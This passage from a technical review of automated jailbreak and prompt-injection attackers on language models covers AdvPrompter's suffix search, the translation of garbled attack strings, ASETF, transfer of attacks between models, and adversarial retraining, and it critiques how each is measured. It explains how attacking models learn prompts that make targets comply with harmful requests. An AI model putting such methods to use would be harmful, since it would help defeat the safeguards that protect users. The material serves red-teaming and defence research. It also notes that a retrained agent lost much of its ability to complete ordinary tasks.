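In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) replaced reinforcement learning with repeated rounds of search and supervised learning. Their attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of up to 30 tokens. It starts as Llama-2-7b without chat training, and the same model, before any attacker training, serves as the reference.

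For a request $u$, a suffix $q$ and a desired compliant opening $y$ of the target's response, the search tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\sum_{t}\tfrac{1}{t}\log p_\phi(y_t \mid u, q, y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{t}\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(q_t \mid u, q_{<t}).$$

The first term is small when the target is likely to begin by complying. The factor $1/t$ gives the first word of the response the most weight, since a target that has begun to comply will often continue. The second term is small when the suffix is likely to follow the request in ordinary text. The formula doesn't use a judge, but the tester needs the target's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

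The search builds the suffix token by token. At each step, it samples 48 candidate tokens from the attacker's own predictions, calculates the loss for each, and keeps four promising partial suffixes. The attacker then learns to imitate the finished suffixes, with priority for those that succeeded. As it improves, it proposes better candidates for the next search.

Sampling candidate tokens from the attacker helps keep prompts readable even without the second term. A token that the attacker would write once in a thousand times has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 48 candidates, so a long run of such tokens is very unlikely. A gradient-based search, by contrast, can consider any token in the vocabulary.

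Paulus and colleagues used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and kept a fifth of them for testing. They compared their attacker with two gradient-based searches: GCG, which ignores readability, and AutoDAN, which favours likely text. Each baseline produced one suffix for all the test requests. The table gives results for three of the six targets. A "warm start" means the attacker first learned from suffixes found against Vicuna-13b.

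| Target | Method | Success on first attempt | Success within ten attempts | Perplexity of suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | AdvPrompter | 33.4% | 87.5% | 12 |
| | AutoDAN | 63.2% | 84.9% | 76 |
| | GCG | 36.7% | 82.7% | 91,473 |
| Vicuna-13b | AdvPrompter | 19.5% | 67.5% | 16 |
| | AutoDAN | 23.1% | 78.4% | 79 |
| | GCG | 29.4% | 81.2% | 104,750 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | AdvPrompter | 1.0% | 7.7% | 87 |
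| | AdvPrompter, warm start | 12.5% | 46.1% | 159 |
| | AutoDAN | 1.0% | 2.1% | 374 |
| | GCG | 1.0% | 2.1% | 106,375 |

AdvPrompter's clearest advantage is in perplexity. Its success rate depends on the target and on how many attempts the tester allows. On Vicuna-7b, AutoDAN succeeded almost twice as often on the first attempt, and on Vicuna-13b both baselines did better than AdvPrompter. AdvPrompter's practical strength is speed. Once trained, it writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while the baselines took around six hours to produce each new suffix for all requests. Paulus and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on AdvBench in their 2024 preprint, but only "highly competitive" ones in the version published in 2025.

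The warm start gave the attacker suffixes found against an easier target, which helped it through the early stage, when almost nothing works. It made the largest difference on the best-defended target, where success within ten attempts rose from 7.7% to 46.1%, but it also nearly doubled the perplexity of the attacker's output there.

The same team also trained the attacker with PPO. The attacker learned to attack a single request, but its success rate did not improve when it trained on the full set. The team attributes this to the huge number of possible suffixes and the rarity of successful ones. A search that tests 48 candidates at every token gets feedback much earlier than an algorithm that scores only complete suffixes. However, the team did not fine-tune the attacker before applying PPO, so the result does not show whether PPO would work after fine-tuning.

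To test transfer, Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter and two baselines on Vicuna-13b, then used them to attack other models. AdvPrompter was the weakest of the three on Vicuna-13b, but it beat both baselines on every new target, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, except Llama-2. Readability may have helped, but AdvPrompter also writes a new suffix for each request, while the baselines attach the same one to every request. The experiment did not separate the effects of these two differences.

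They also fine-tuned Vicuna-7b to refuse 2,000 of the attacker's prompts. The attacker's success rate within six attempts on unseen requests fell from 81.8% to 3.8%, and Vicuna lost almost no general knowledge. Even after further training against the fine-tuned model, the attacker was only about a third as successful as against the original.

Low perplexity did not always mean natural text. Three of the four GPT-4 suffixes shown in the preprint contain runs of numbers or clock times that no person would add to such a request. These runs are fairly predictable once they have begun, so they may raise perplexity little under the reference model. The reported perplexity is also a weak check because it comes from the same model that guided the search. *FLRT* (2024) reports the same problem in a different search for fluent attacks, where adding a likelihood term lowered perplexity but the prompts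 still looked unnatural to people. *FLRT* addressed this partly by penalizing repeated tokens.

### Translating a garbled string

Rewriting, in the strict sense, starts from an existing attack. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) rewrote strings from gradient-based optimisation, which often succeed on the model used to find them but fail on others. They suspected that these strings carry some meaning despite their appearance. In their method, called adversarial prompt translation, a language model first interprets what the string might add to the request, such as a change of format or purpose. It then writes an ordinary prompt that combines the request with this interpretation.

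With at most ten queries per request, the translated prompts succeeded on an average of 81.8% of HarmBench requests across seven commercial models, including versions of GPT and Claude 3. On AdvBench, the method succeeded more than 90% of the time against Llama-2 chat models.

These results are strong evidence that the whole procedure produces attacks that work on models not used to optimise the strings. However, the 81.8% figure for commercial models measures success within ten attempts. If all requests were equally difficult and attempts were independent, a 16% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach it.

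The garbled strings may not be the reason the translated prompts succeed. The language model writes a whole new prompt, and its wording might work without anything taken from the string. Only a comparison with rephrasing alone could show how much of the 81.8% depends on the strings.

In *ASETF*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this rewriting instead of instructing one. Their attack starts by optimising a series of vectors, of the kind a language model uses internally to represent tokens, until they make the target comply. A penalty keeps the vectors close to those of real tokens, but they need not match any exactly.

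The translator is GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences. It was given the first sentence as ordinary text and the second only as the target model's vectors with random noise added, and had to recover the second sentence's words. During an attack, the harmful request replaces the first sentence and the optimised vectors replace those of the second. Training on several targets' vectors at once is meant to produce suffixes that work on all of them.

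Wang and colleagues report higher success rates and more fluent prompts than earlier methods, as well as successful attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini. The translator is trained to recover text, without any test of whether that text works as an attack. When the optimised vectors are far from any real sentence, the translator may produce plausible text by relying on the request and the patterns of English it has learned. The suffix could then work for reasons unrelated to the vectors, an uncertainty that also affects Li and colleagues' result.

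### Checking a rewritten prompt

A tester should first run the rewrite on the model that the original prompt attacked, sampling several responses per prompt, even when the aim is to attack another model. A rewrite that fails on the original model but works on another may be a useful attack, but it does not explain the weakness that the original prompt exposed.

The next check is whether the request has kept its meaning. In an example from Paulus and colleagues, a suffix turned a request for advice on bullying people online into a request for phrases that would help someone recognise bullying. The target gave a harmless answer, but their default judge, which only checked for words of refusal, counted it as a successful attack. The judge should therefore compare the response with the original request, not the rewritten one.

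Scoring responses against the original request can change the ranking of methods. When Paulus and colleagues rescored their results with StrongREJECT, which uses GPT-4 to make this comparison, AdvPrompter's first-attempt success rate on Mistral-7b fell from 54.3% to 35.1%, while GCG's fell only from 46.2% to 41.4%. This put GCG ahead on this measure, although Paulus and colleagues write in their preprint that the order of the methods stayed the same.

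An automatic check of meaning will also miss some cases. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model to paraphrase text, including film reviews, in ways that misled classifiers. The reward included checks that each rewrite was valid, but some invalid ones passed. The model learned, among other strategies, to put part of an English sentence into French. People should therefore read a sample of the rewrites next to the original requests.

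In the same work, the trained model misled the classifiers far more often than the paraphraser it started from. A study of prompt translation needs a similar baseline, because a capable rewriter may have learned many attacks in its own training. When asked to make a harmful request read naturally, it may add a fictional setting or an innocent purpose that was not in the garbled prompt.

The tester can measure this by giving the same rewriter the original request without the attack. A stricter control is to give it the request with a garbled string that is known not to work. The rewriter then follows the same procedure and has the same opportunity to invent a meaning. The figures below are invented:

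| What the target receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original request | 3% |
| Plain paraphrase of the request | 28% |
| Working garbled prompt | 60% |
| Rewrite of the working garbled prompt | 45% |
| Rewrite of a garbled prompt that does not work | 42% |

The last row suggests that the working string contributed only about 3 of the 42 points between the first and fourth rows, and that the rewriter supplied nearly all of the attack. Without that row, a reader would credit the translation with the full 42. The rewritten prompts would still be valid tests of the target, but the search for garbled strings would have been largely a waste of time, and the rewriter's interpretation would do little to explain why those strings worked.

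Every row needs the same number of attempts. A rewriter that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so ten rewrites will usually look better than one original even if each rewrite is less effective. Paulus and colleagues found that even their baseline, Llama-2-7b without any attack training, succeeded more often as they sampled more suffixes from it.

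### Applying this to a reinforcement-learned attacker

The evidence for rewriting prompts in plain language comes from gradient-optimised attacks. No published study appears to have rewritten a reinforcement-learned attacker's prompts and tested the results, so it is an inference that the method would work on them too.

A reinforcement-learned attacker's prompts are often easier to interpret than an optimised string. A rewriter could repair the broken phrases in Lee and colleagues' prompts with few changes. But the attack may depend on the broken wording. If so, a faithful repair would turn the prompt back into a plain harmful request, which the target would refuse.

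If a prompt stops working once its grammar is corrected, the weakness probably lies in how the target handles garbled text. The rewrite may also reveal that the target refused the original prompt and the judge scored the response wrongly, as long as a different judge scores both versions. Casper and colleagues could have rewritten their attacker's prompts to test whether the repeated words mattered.

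Rewriting doesn't help with mode collapse. Rewriting ten thousand versions of one question produces ten thousand paraphrases, which may look more varied without testing anything new. A tester should therefore cluster the prompts first and rewrite a few from each cluster. This also reduces the number of responses needed from the target. Testing 500 prompts in all five versions shown above, with five responses each, takes 12,500 responses, while the search by Lee and colleagues took roughly 1.6 million.

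## Measuring transfer to other models

A transfer rate depends on which prompts the tester sends to the new model, how many responses the tester collects for each prompt, and which judge scores them. Researchers make these choices differently, so rates from different papers usually can't be compared. Even a carefully measured rate means little unless the reader also knows how often an untrained attacker's prompts succeed on the same model.

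### A fair test

The tester should draw prompts at random from the finished attacker and finalize the list before sending any of them to a new model. If the new model's responses influence the list, the test measures adaptation to that model. Lee and colleagues, for example, took the prompts stored during one search, rescored them on a new target, and retrained the attacker on those that worked. This avoids a second search, but the resulting success rate is not a transfer rate because the attacker has adapted to the new target.

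The list should include prompts that failed on the source target. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts succeed on the source target, 100 succeed on the new model, and 40 succeed on both. The transfer rate over all 1,000 prompts is 10%, but 40% of the prompts that succeeded on the source target also succeed on the new model. Both figures are useful, and a paper should specify which one it reports.

Some studies run the attacker itself on the new model instead of a fixed list of its prompts. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trains a bandit, a simple learner that tracks which options earn rewards, and then uses it on another model without retraining. If an attacker sees none of the new model's responses, its success rate is on average the same as a fixed list's, but only a list lets the tester check which prompts worked on both models. An attacker that holds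 a conversation reads the new model's replies between messages, so its success partly reflects adaptation to that model.

When attacks are hidden in outside text, the surrounding task can change as well as the model. *Learning to Inject* (2026) therefore distinguishes reusing an attack string for the same goal in new contexts from reusing it for new tasks. Its test on new tasks has only eight combinations of user task and attack goal, so if each were tried once, a single result would change the success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

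The tester must also sample the same number of responses per prompt from every model and combine them by the same rule. Suppose a target gives a harmful response to a prompt 30% of the time. The prompt has a 30% chance of counting as a success if the tester samples one response, 16% if at least three of five must be harmful, and 83% if one of five is enough. Temperature, response length and any standing instructions to the model can also affect the rate of harmful responses.

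The same judge has to score every model's responses, or a difference between judges will look like a difference between models. But if that judge gives a prompt a high score even when the target refuses, as the hate-speech classifier used by Lee and colleagues did, the prompt will seem to transfer to every model. A tester can find these prompts by pairing each one with the same stock refusal and scoring the pair.

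Another check is to rescore the attacks with a second judge. Kwon and colleagues trained their attacker with Llama Guard 3 and rescored its attacks with ShieldGemma, a different safety classifier. The success rate on the source target hardly changed, going from 92.55% to 93.6%, but unique attacks fell from 134 to 107. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* uses a language model as the judge in training, while some of its tests use detectors from garak, an open tool for scanning language models. The trained attackers still did better than the untrained one.

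Counting unique attacks as well as successes shows whether a high success rate comes from many versions of one prompt, but the count depends on the clustering method. Kwon and colleagues compared their attacker with the published Jailbreak-R1 model on the source target. Their attacker had 976 successes in 1,024 prompts and Jailbreak-R1 had 79. Greedy clustering sorted these successes into 107 groups for their attacker and 78 for Jailbreak-R1, a modest lead. HDBSCAN, which counts only dense groups, gave 81 and 8, a tenfold lead.

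The number of unique attacks also can't exceed the number of successes. 78 of Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes were distinct, so a longer list of prompts would probably have narrowed the gap. It helps to compare attackers at equal numbers of successes as well as prompts.

### What an untrained attacker would achieve

Some prompts will succeed on a new model regardless of what the attacker has learned. The tester therefore needs a baseline from the attacker's language model before reinforcement learning, with the same number of prompts and attempts.

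*Red-TTT* (2026) compares an attacker that keeps learning while it attacks a particular model with a control that doesn't learn but gets the same number of attempts. The researchers took the prompts that each attacker produced for 200 harmful requests and sent them to a model that neither had attacked.

| New model | Source target | Learning attacker | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 24.5% |
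| GPT-4.1-mini | gpt-oss-20b | 25.5% | 19.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3-8B | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The control shows that learning accounts for at most 4.5 points of the 29%. The differences in the three rows are 9, 13 and 0 requests out of 200, and the first could be due to chance. The evidence better supports the paper's more cautious conclusion that adapting to one model did not make the prompts less general.

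A tester should also train the attacker several times, because two runs of the same method can produce different attacks. Drawing several lists of prompts from one trained attacker measures only sampling variation. The tester should also vary the model the attacker trains against. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which studies multi-turn attacks, finds that transfer depends heavily on this choice. Its attacker trained against gpt-oss-20b did well on Qwen2.5-7B but less well on Llama-3.1-8B.

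### Ten models that the attacker had not seen

Lee and colleagues followed much of this procedure. They trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, drew 1,024 prompts from each, and sent the same kinds of list to ten other models. In their few-shot prompting baseline, GPT-2 with no attack training read five example attacks and wrote another. The smoothed attacker is the one they retrained on successful prompts from a GFlowNet search.

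| Model | Few-shot prompting | GFlowNet search only | Smoothed attacker | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b-it (source) | 18.31% | 11.57% | 85.16% | 98.45% |
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 17.47% | 12.28% | 77.16% | 0% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 24.89% | 14.74% | 67.84% | 0% |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 19.57% | 11.03% | 61.94% | 0% |
| Starling-7b-beta | 27.31% | 20.75% | 67.21% | 0% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 25.48% | 43.64% | 66.63% | 90.81% |
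| Llama-3-70b-instruct | 20.34% | 13.21% | 52.01% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 8.51% | 6.20% | 29.98% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 8.13% | 5.15% | 27.39% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 7.86% | 4.48% | 24.28% | 0% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 7.71% | 4.59% | 22.94% | 0% |

The smoothed attacker's prompts transferred best to every model except Mistral. About 50% succeeded on average across the ten new models, compared with 17% for few-shot prompting. The highest rate, 77.16%, was on Gemma-1.1-2b-it, but this is weak evidence of transfer to an unrelated product because that model is an updated version of the source target.

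The smoothed attacker's success rate was 77.16% on Gemma-1.1-2b-it and 27.39% on Llama-2-7b-chat. The baseline, few-shot prompting, was also less successful on Llama, at 8.13% compared with 17.47% on Gemma. On every new model, the smoothed attacker succeeded between 2.5 and 4.4 times as often as the baseline. Much of the variation in its transfer rate therefore reflects how readily each model responds to harmful requests.

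The baseline also shows a weakness in the GFlowNet search. Before retraining, the attacker did worse than few-shot prompting on the source target and on nine of the ten new models. Without the baseline, the attacker's 20.75% on Starling could have looked like successful transfer.

REINFORCE scored 98.45% on the source model, 90.81% on Mistral and zero on the other nine models. Lee and colleagues attribute the zeros to prompts tailored to Gemma-2b-it. But this attacker wrote almost the same prompt 1,024 times, so each score is close to a single observation. We know that one prompt worked on two models and failed on nine, but not how well such an attacker's prompts would transfer if training had settled on a different one.

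The same problem affects less extreme cases. Suppose an attacker's 1,024 prompts fall into 20 equal groups, and all the prompts in a group succeed or fail together. If each group has a 30% chance of success, the standard deviation of the measured rate is about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points if all 1,024 prompts were independent. Drawing another list from the same attacker would not reveal this uncertainty, because the new list would contain the same 20 groups.

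The table has no column for PPO with novelty rewards because none of its prompts succeeded on any model, including its source target. Its zeros on the other models are therefore not evidence about transfer.

### Why the ratio to the source rate misleads

The transfer rate divided by the source rate can exceed 100%, so it can't be read as the share of attacks that survived. The ratio is 67.21/85.16, or 79%, for the smoothed attacker on Starling, and 27.31/18.31, or 149%, for few-shot prompting.

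The ratio exceeds 100%, so it can't be the share of prompts working on Gemma-2b-it that also worked on Starling. At least 9 in every 100 few-shot prompts worked on Starling after failing on Gemma-2b-it, so they did not transfer.

The ratio also rises when an attacker does worse on the source model. Its average over the ten new models is 118% for the GFlowNet search, 91% for few-shot prompting and 58% for the smoothed attacker. This reverses the order of their average transfer rates, which are 14%, 17% and 50% respectively. A tester who wants prompts that work on other models should compare transfer rates instead. To find out how many prompts that worked on the source also work on another model, the tester has to track individual prompts from one to the other.

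Errors in the source rate also affect the ratio. A second table by Lee and colleagues lists the source rate for few-shot prompting as 26.71% instead of 18.31%, which would reduce the method's ratio on Starling to 102%.

The figures for the starting attacker, which had learned only to imitate harmful requests, disagree even more. Its source rate is 3.94% in one table, 14.99% in another and apparently 0.39% in a third. The lowest is the most plausible because the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points across five lists of prompts. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 points at 0.39%, but 0.6 at 3.94% and 1.1 at 14.99%. At 0.39%, filtering 320,000 prompts from the starting attacker would yield about 1,250 successes, a tenth of the earlier estimate based on the 4% figure. This strengthens the case that the GFlowNet search was useful.

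The same calculation suggests that the experiment did not repeat the training. For $n$ independent prompts with a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation from the draw alone is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the smoothed attacker, this gives errors of 1.1 points on the source target and 1.4 on Llama-2-7b-chat. The reported values are 1.09 and 1.24, and the other models' values are similarly close. Lee and colleagues describe their results as averages over five runs. These were probably five lists from one attacker, since five separately trained attackers would probably have differed more. If so, the small errors mean that the rates are precise for that attacker, but another training run could give quite different rates.

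### GPT-4o and the age of the targets

Lee and colleagues also tested transfer to GPT-4o, a commercial model. An attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat wrote five lists of 1,024 prompts, and on average 65% of the prompts drew harmful responses from GPT-4o. The same method succeeded 62.7% of the time on Llama-2-7b-chat.

This is good evidence that an attacker trained on an open model can produce prompts that work on a commercial one. But the paper gives no few-shot result for GPT-4o, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. If GPT-4o was more willing than Llama-2-7b-chat to respond to such requests, an untrained attacker might also have scored well.

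The ten open models and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates should not serve as estimates for current products. *Climbing the Hill* offers more recent evidence for attacks hidden in outside text. Its attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra and then attacked six other frontier models without retraining. Its first attempts succeeded more often than a fixed baseline attack on all six. This shows that learned attacks can still transfer between frontier models, but the attacker wrote prompts for a different kind of task, so the result does not update the 65% figure.

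### A newer test with wide margins

Kwon and colleagues tested transfer to somewhat newer open models, using an attacker trained against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They compared it with few-shot prompting, an older GFlowNet method, Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming, which varies prompts over a fixed grid of topics and styles. Each cell below gives the number of unique attacks, then the success rate, averaged over three trials of 1,024 prompts.

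| Attacker | Gemma3-4B | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 24; 2.6% | 30; 3.3% | 4; under 1% | 78; 9% |
| Older GFlowNet method | 3; 11.3% | 6; 32.2% | 3; 3% | 6; 31% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 31; 3.0% | 46; 4.7% | 16; 2% | 32; 3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 31; 3.3% | 31; 3.6% | 15; 2% | 69; 8% |
| Kwon and colleagues' attacker | 35; 15.0% | 52; 15.0% | 37; 18% | 90; 51% |

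The success rates in the last two columns differ from the published ones because the paper appears to have labeled fractions as percentages. It reports that its attacker had a 0.51% success rate on gpt-oss-20B and found 90 unique attacks. But 0.51% of 1,024 prompts is only about five successes, too few to include 90 unique attacks. If 0.51 is a fraction, there were about 520 successes, which is consistent with 90 unique attacks. The other entries in these two columns also make sense only as fractions.

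Scores vary widely across the three trials. On Llama3.2-3B, the older GFlowNet method scored 32.19% with a spread of 32.12, and the newer attacker scored 15.01% with a spread of 17.40. These spreads are more likely standard deviations than variances, as the caption calls them. The newer attacker's count of unique attacks on the same model averaged 52.00 with a spread of 8.49, and three whole numbers with that average can't have a variance of 8.49. Rates of 4%, 6% and 35% would give roughly the newer attacker's result, so three trials are too few to tell which method transfers better to this model.

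The older method's prompts formed only three to six unique attacks on each new model, so its success rate depended on whether a few groups of similar prompts happened to work. This helps explain why the rate varied so much. For the newer attacker, the number of unique attacks was steadier than the success rate, probably because one large group can change the success rate greatly but counts as only one unique attack.

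Kwon and colleagues' attacker, whose transfer performance they call overwhelming, found the most unique attacks on all four models, but its lead over the best alternative was often small: 35 against 31 on Gemma3-4B, 52 against 46 on Llama3.2-3B and 90 against 78 on gpt-oss-20B. Its own counts had standard deviations between 8 and 24, so none of these leads is convincing alone. The lead on Qwen3-4B, 37 against 16, is larger but also uncertain.

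Against the model it was trained on, the trained attacker found about six times as many unique attacks as few-shot prompting did. On three of the four new models, it found only 1.1 to 1.8 times as many. Its individual prompts still succeeded several times as often, so the training did carry over. But a tester looking for distinct weaknesses in gpt-oss-20B would have found nearly as many by asking an untrained model for 1,024 prompts.

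The paper's 66.11% success rate for Rainbow Teaming on the source target also needs caution. That rate implies about 677 successes, but the paper's clustering analysis counts 38, which would be a rate near 4%. The lower rate would fit the method's results elsewhere much better. The paper attributes a drop to 2.3% under ShieldGemma to a weakness of the method, but if the original rate was about 4%, it hardly dropped.

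### Testing a target after retraining

When developers fine-tune a target to refuse known attacks, it becomes in effect a new model, and testing whether attacks transfer to it shows which ones the fine-tuning missed.

Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each of six methods, had Gemma-2b-it write a refusal to each prompt, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each method's prompts and refusals. They then attacked every copy with prompts from every method. The table gives the success rates of three methods.

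| Training prompts | Few-shot attack | GFlowNet search attack | Smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.31% | 11.57% | 85.16% |
| Few-shot prompting | 15.18% | 10.82% | 82.50% |
| Starting attacker | 18.50% | 11.93% | 92.27% |
| REINFORCE | 17.21% | 11.09% | 81.09% |
| GFlowNet search only | 17.68% | 11.13% | 88.07% |
| Smoothed attacker | 1.68% | 0.74% | 3.75% |

Only training on the smoothed attacker's prompts gave much protection. The table omits the copy trained on prompts from PPO with novelty rewards because most of that copy's published results match the original model's to two decimal places, with two columns apparently swapped.

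Lee and colleagues credit diversity, but the sets also differed in how many successful attacks they contained. At the measured rates, about 870 of the smoothed attacker's 1,024 prompts would have worked on the original target, and about 120 of the GFlowNet search's. Most of the GFlowNet prompts therefore trained the model to refuse requests it already refused. Training on them did little to protect it against the same method, whose success rate went from 11.57% to 11.13%.

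REINFORCE supplied about 1,000 successful prompts, but nearly all were the same, and the smoothed attacker still succeeded 81% of the time against the copy trained on them. The experiment suggests that the training set needs many successful prompts that differ from one another. To measure the effect of diversity alone, a researcher would have to give each copy the same number of successful prompts.

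Kwon and colleagues ran a similar test in both directions. Training the target on prompts from the older GFlowNet method reduced their attacker's success rate from 92.55% to 22.53%. Training it on their attacker's prompts reduced the older method's rate from 93.75% to 0.03%, or about one successful prompt across three lists of 1,024.

This asymmetry suggests that the newer attacker's prompts covered nearly everything the older method had found, but not the reverse. But the older method had only about 18 unique attacks to block, so the 0.03% figure is weaker evidence than 3,072 independent failures would be. Training on the older method's narrow set of prompts also blocked roughly three quarters of the newer attacker's prompts. Counting only unique attacks, 43 of 134, or about a third, remained unblocked.

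### Retraining the target during the search

*Active Attacks*, which retrains the target between rounds of the attacker's search, includes the same kind of two-way test. It compares the combined prompts from all rounds with those of the smoothed GFlowNet attacker, which trained against a fixed target. The table shows the paper's published defence rates converted to success rates, with standard deviations over three runs where they matter most.

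| Target | New prompts on the original target | New prompts after training on the smoothed attacker's prompts | Smoothed attacker's prompts after training on the new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.4% | 31.3% ± 25.5 | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.6% | 23.8% ± 7.2 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 94.0% | 26.2% ± 37.0 | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 31.3% ± 19.4 | 0.26% |

Around a quarter to a third of the new prompts still worked on targets trained on the smoothed attacker's prompts, while almost none of the smoothed attacker's prompts worked on targets trained on the new ones. This asymmetry appeared on all four targets, which makes it more credible than any single result with such large spreads.

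The abstract of *Active Attacks* presents the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. But these rates come from different attackers and different retrained copies of the target, so neither is a starting point for the other. The 0.07% corresponds to about two successful prompts across three lists of 1,024, and two more successes would have halved the ratio. On Llama-3.2-3B, the ratio is undefined because the denominator is zero.

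The researchers also tested whether the prompts can protect other models. They collected prompts by attacking Qwen2.5-1.5B, then used them to fine-tune nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. These models resisted 97.5% to 99.4% of the test attacks, compared with 56% to 99.7% when trained on the smoothed attacker's prompts instead. A developer may therefore be able to search for attacks on a small model and use them to protect a large one. However, the test attacks included prompts from the new method, which gave its training set an advantage. The results table also omits the larger models' scores before fine-tuning.

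### A more successful attacker may not give a safer target

These cross-attack tests replay existing prompts. They can show that the target has learned to refuse certain attacks, but a new attacker may find others. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested retrained targets with fresh searches for attacks. The targets were agents that read outside text, and the training attacks came from two reinforcement-learned attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

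PISmith was the more successful attacker. During training against Qwen3-4B, it found a working attack for 69% of 560 task combinations, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer, and it supplied 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were similar, at 27% for PISmith and 25% for RL-Hammer. He and colleagues fine-tuned both target models on each attacker's set of attacks, then tested the fine-tuned models on 40 task combinations from another benchmark. They used three attacks, two of which search for a working prompt over roughly 250 attempts per combination. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks, so lower is better.

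| Target and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised learning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised learning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger sets led to a less robust target in three of the four comparisons. Each task combination is worth 2.5 points, so three of the differences are only one or two combinations. The fourth, eight combinations on Qwen3-4B, is substantial but could still be partly chance. The experiment shows that thousands of extra successes need not bring any visible benefit, but it doesn't establish that a more successful attacker produces worse training data.

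He and colleagues suspect that both attackers reused a few strategies in different words. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, reduced these descriptions to a set of basic strategies, and measured how well the set explained attacks from another source. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two intervals. An attacker that also earned rewards for unfamiliar strategies later reached about 0.60.

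This also affects the count of unique attacks. Clustering prompts by meaning separates a request about fraud from one about weapons even if both use the same trick, and it may group two prompts on one topic that work for different reasons. A developer choosing prompts for retraining needs to know how many ways of getting past the target they contain, and the number of topics can overstate this.

A target that refused everything would pass every test of transfer after retraining. Both Lee and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues found almost no loss on standard benchmarks, but such benchmarks contain few harmless requests that resemble attacks. When He and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks their agents could still complete, the Llama-3.1-8B agent completed 40% before supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks and only 15% afterward. Part of its apparent resistance may therefore have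 come from giving up on tasks.

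## Why prompts transfer, and what raises the rate

Researchers have several explanations for transfer. A new model may simply be easy to attack, or it may share a weakness with the model the attacker was trained against because their makers used similar data and safety training. A varied set of prompts is more likely to contain one that works on the new model. Readable prompts may also work through their meaning, which any capable model understands, while garbled prompts exploit the quirks of a single model. Several of these explanations can be true, but they make different predictions.

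### Easy targets

If a new model's weakness fully explained why prompts transfer to it, an attacker would gain nothing from training against that model. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) report results in *Heads of Security* that can test this. They studied attacks hidden in the outside text that an AI agent reads. They trained four attackers with RL-Hammer, a reinforcement-learning recipe from Wen and colleagues (2025), and tried each attacker's prompts on every target, using 100 goals that were not in the training set. An attack succeeded if the agent's first action used the tool that the attacker wanted.

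Two of the targets are defended versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model. One uses SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in outside text. The other uses HoS, the paper's own defence, which changes how much the model attends to such text.

| Attacker's main training target | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | gpt-oss-20b with HoS | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
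| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 97.2% | 85.2% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b with HoS | 89.0% | 45.6% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 86.8% | 31.0% | 1.6% | 36.0% |

All four attackers also trained against undefended gpt-oss-20b, so the first column of rates doesn't measure transfer. HoS resisted every attacker, which suggests it is hard to attack. But against GPT-5.6-Luna, a commercial model, the attacker trained against it succeeded 36% of the time, while the other three succeeded at most 5.8% of the time. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

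The target's weakness helps explain some lopsided results. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that attack strings transferred better from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-3B than in the other direction. Qwen was also much easier than Llama to attack with strings made on the target itself. However, searching against the better-defended Llama may also have produced stronger strings, and a comparison of two models can't separate these explanations.

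### Similar data and safety training

Lee and colleagues suggested that prompts may transfer because models share training, but did not test this. If shared training matters, prompts should transfer better between related models than between unrelated ones.

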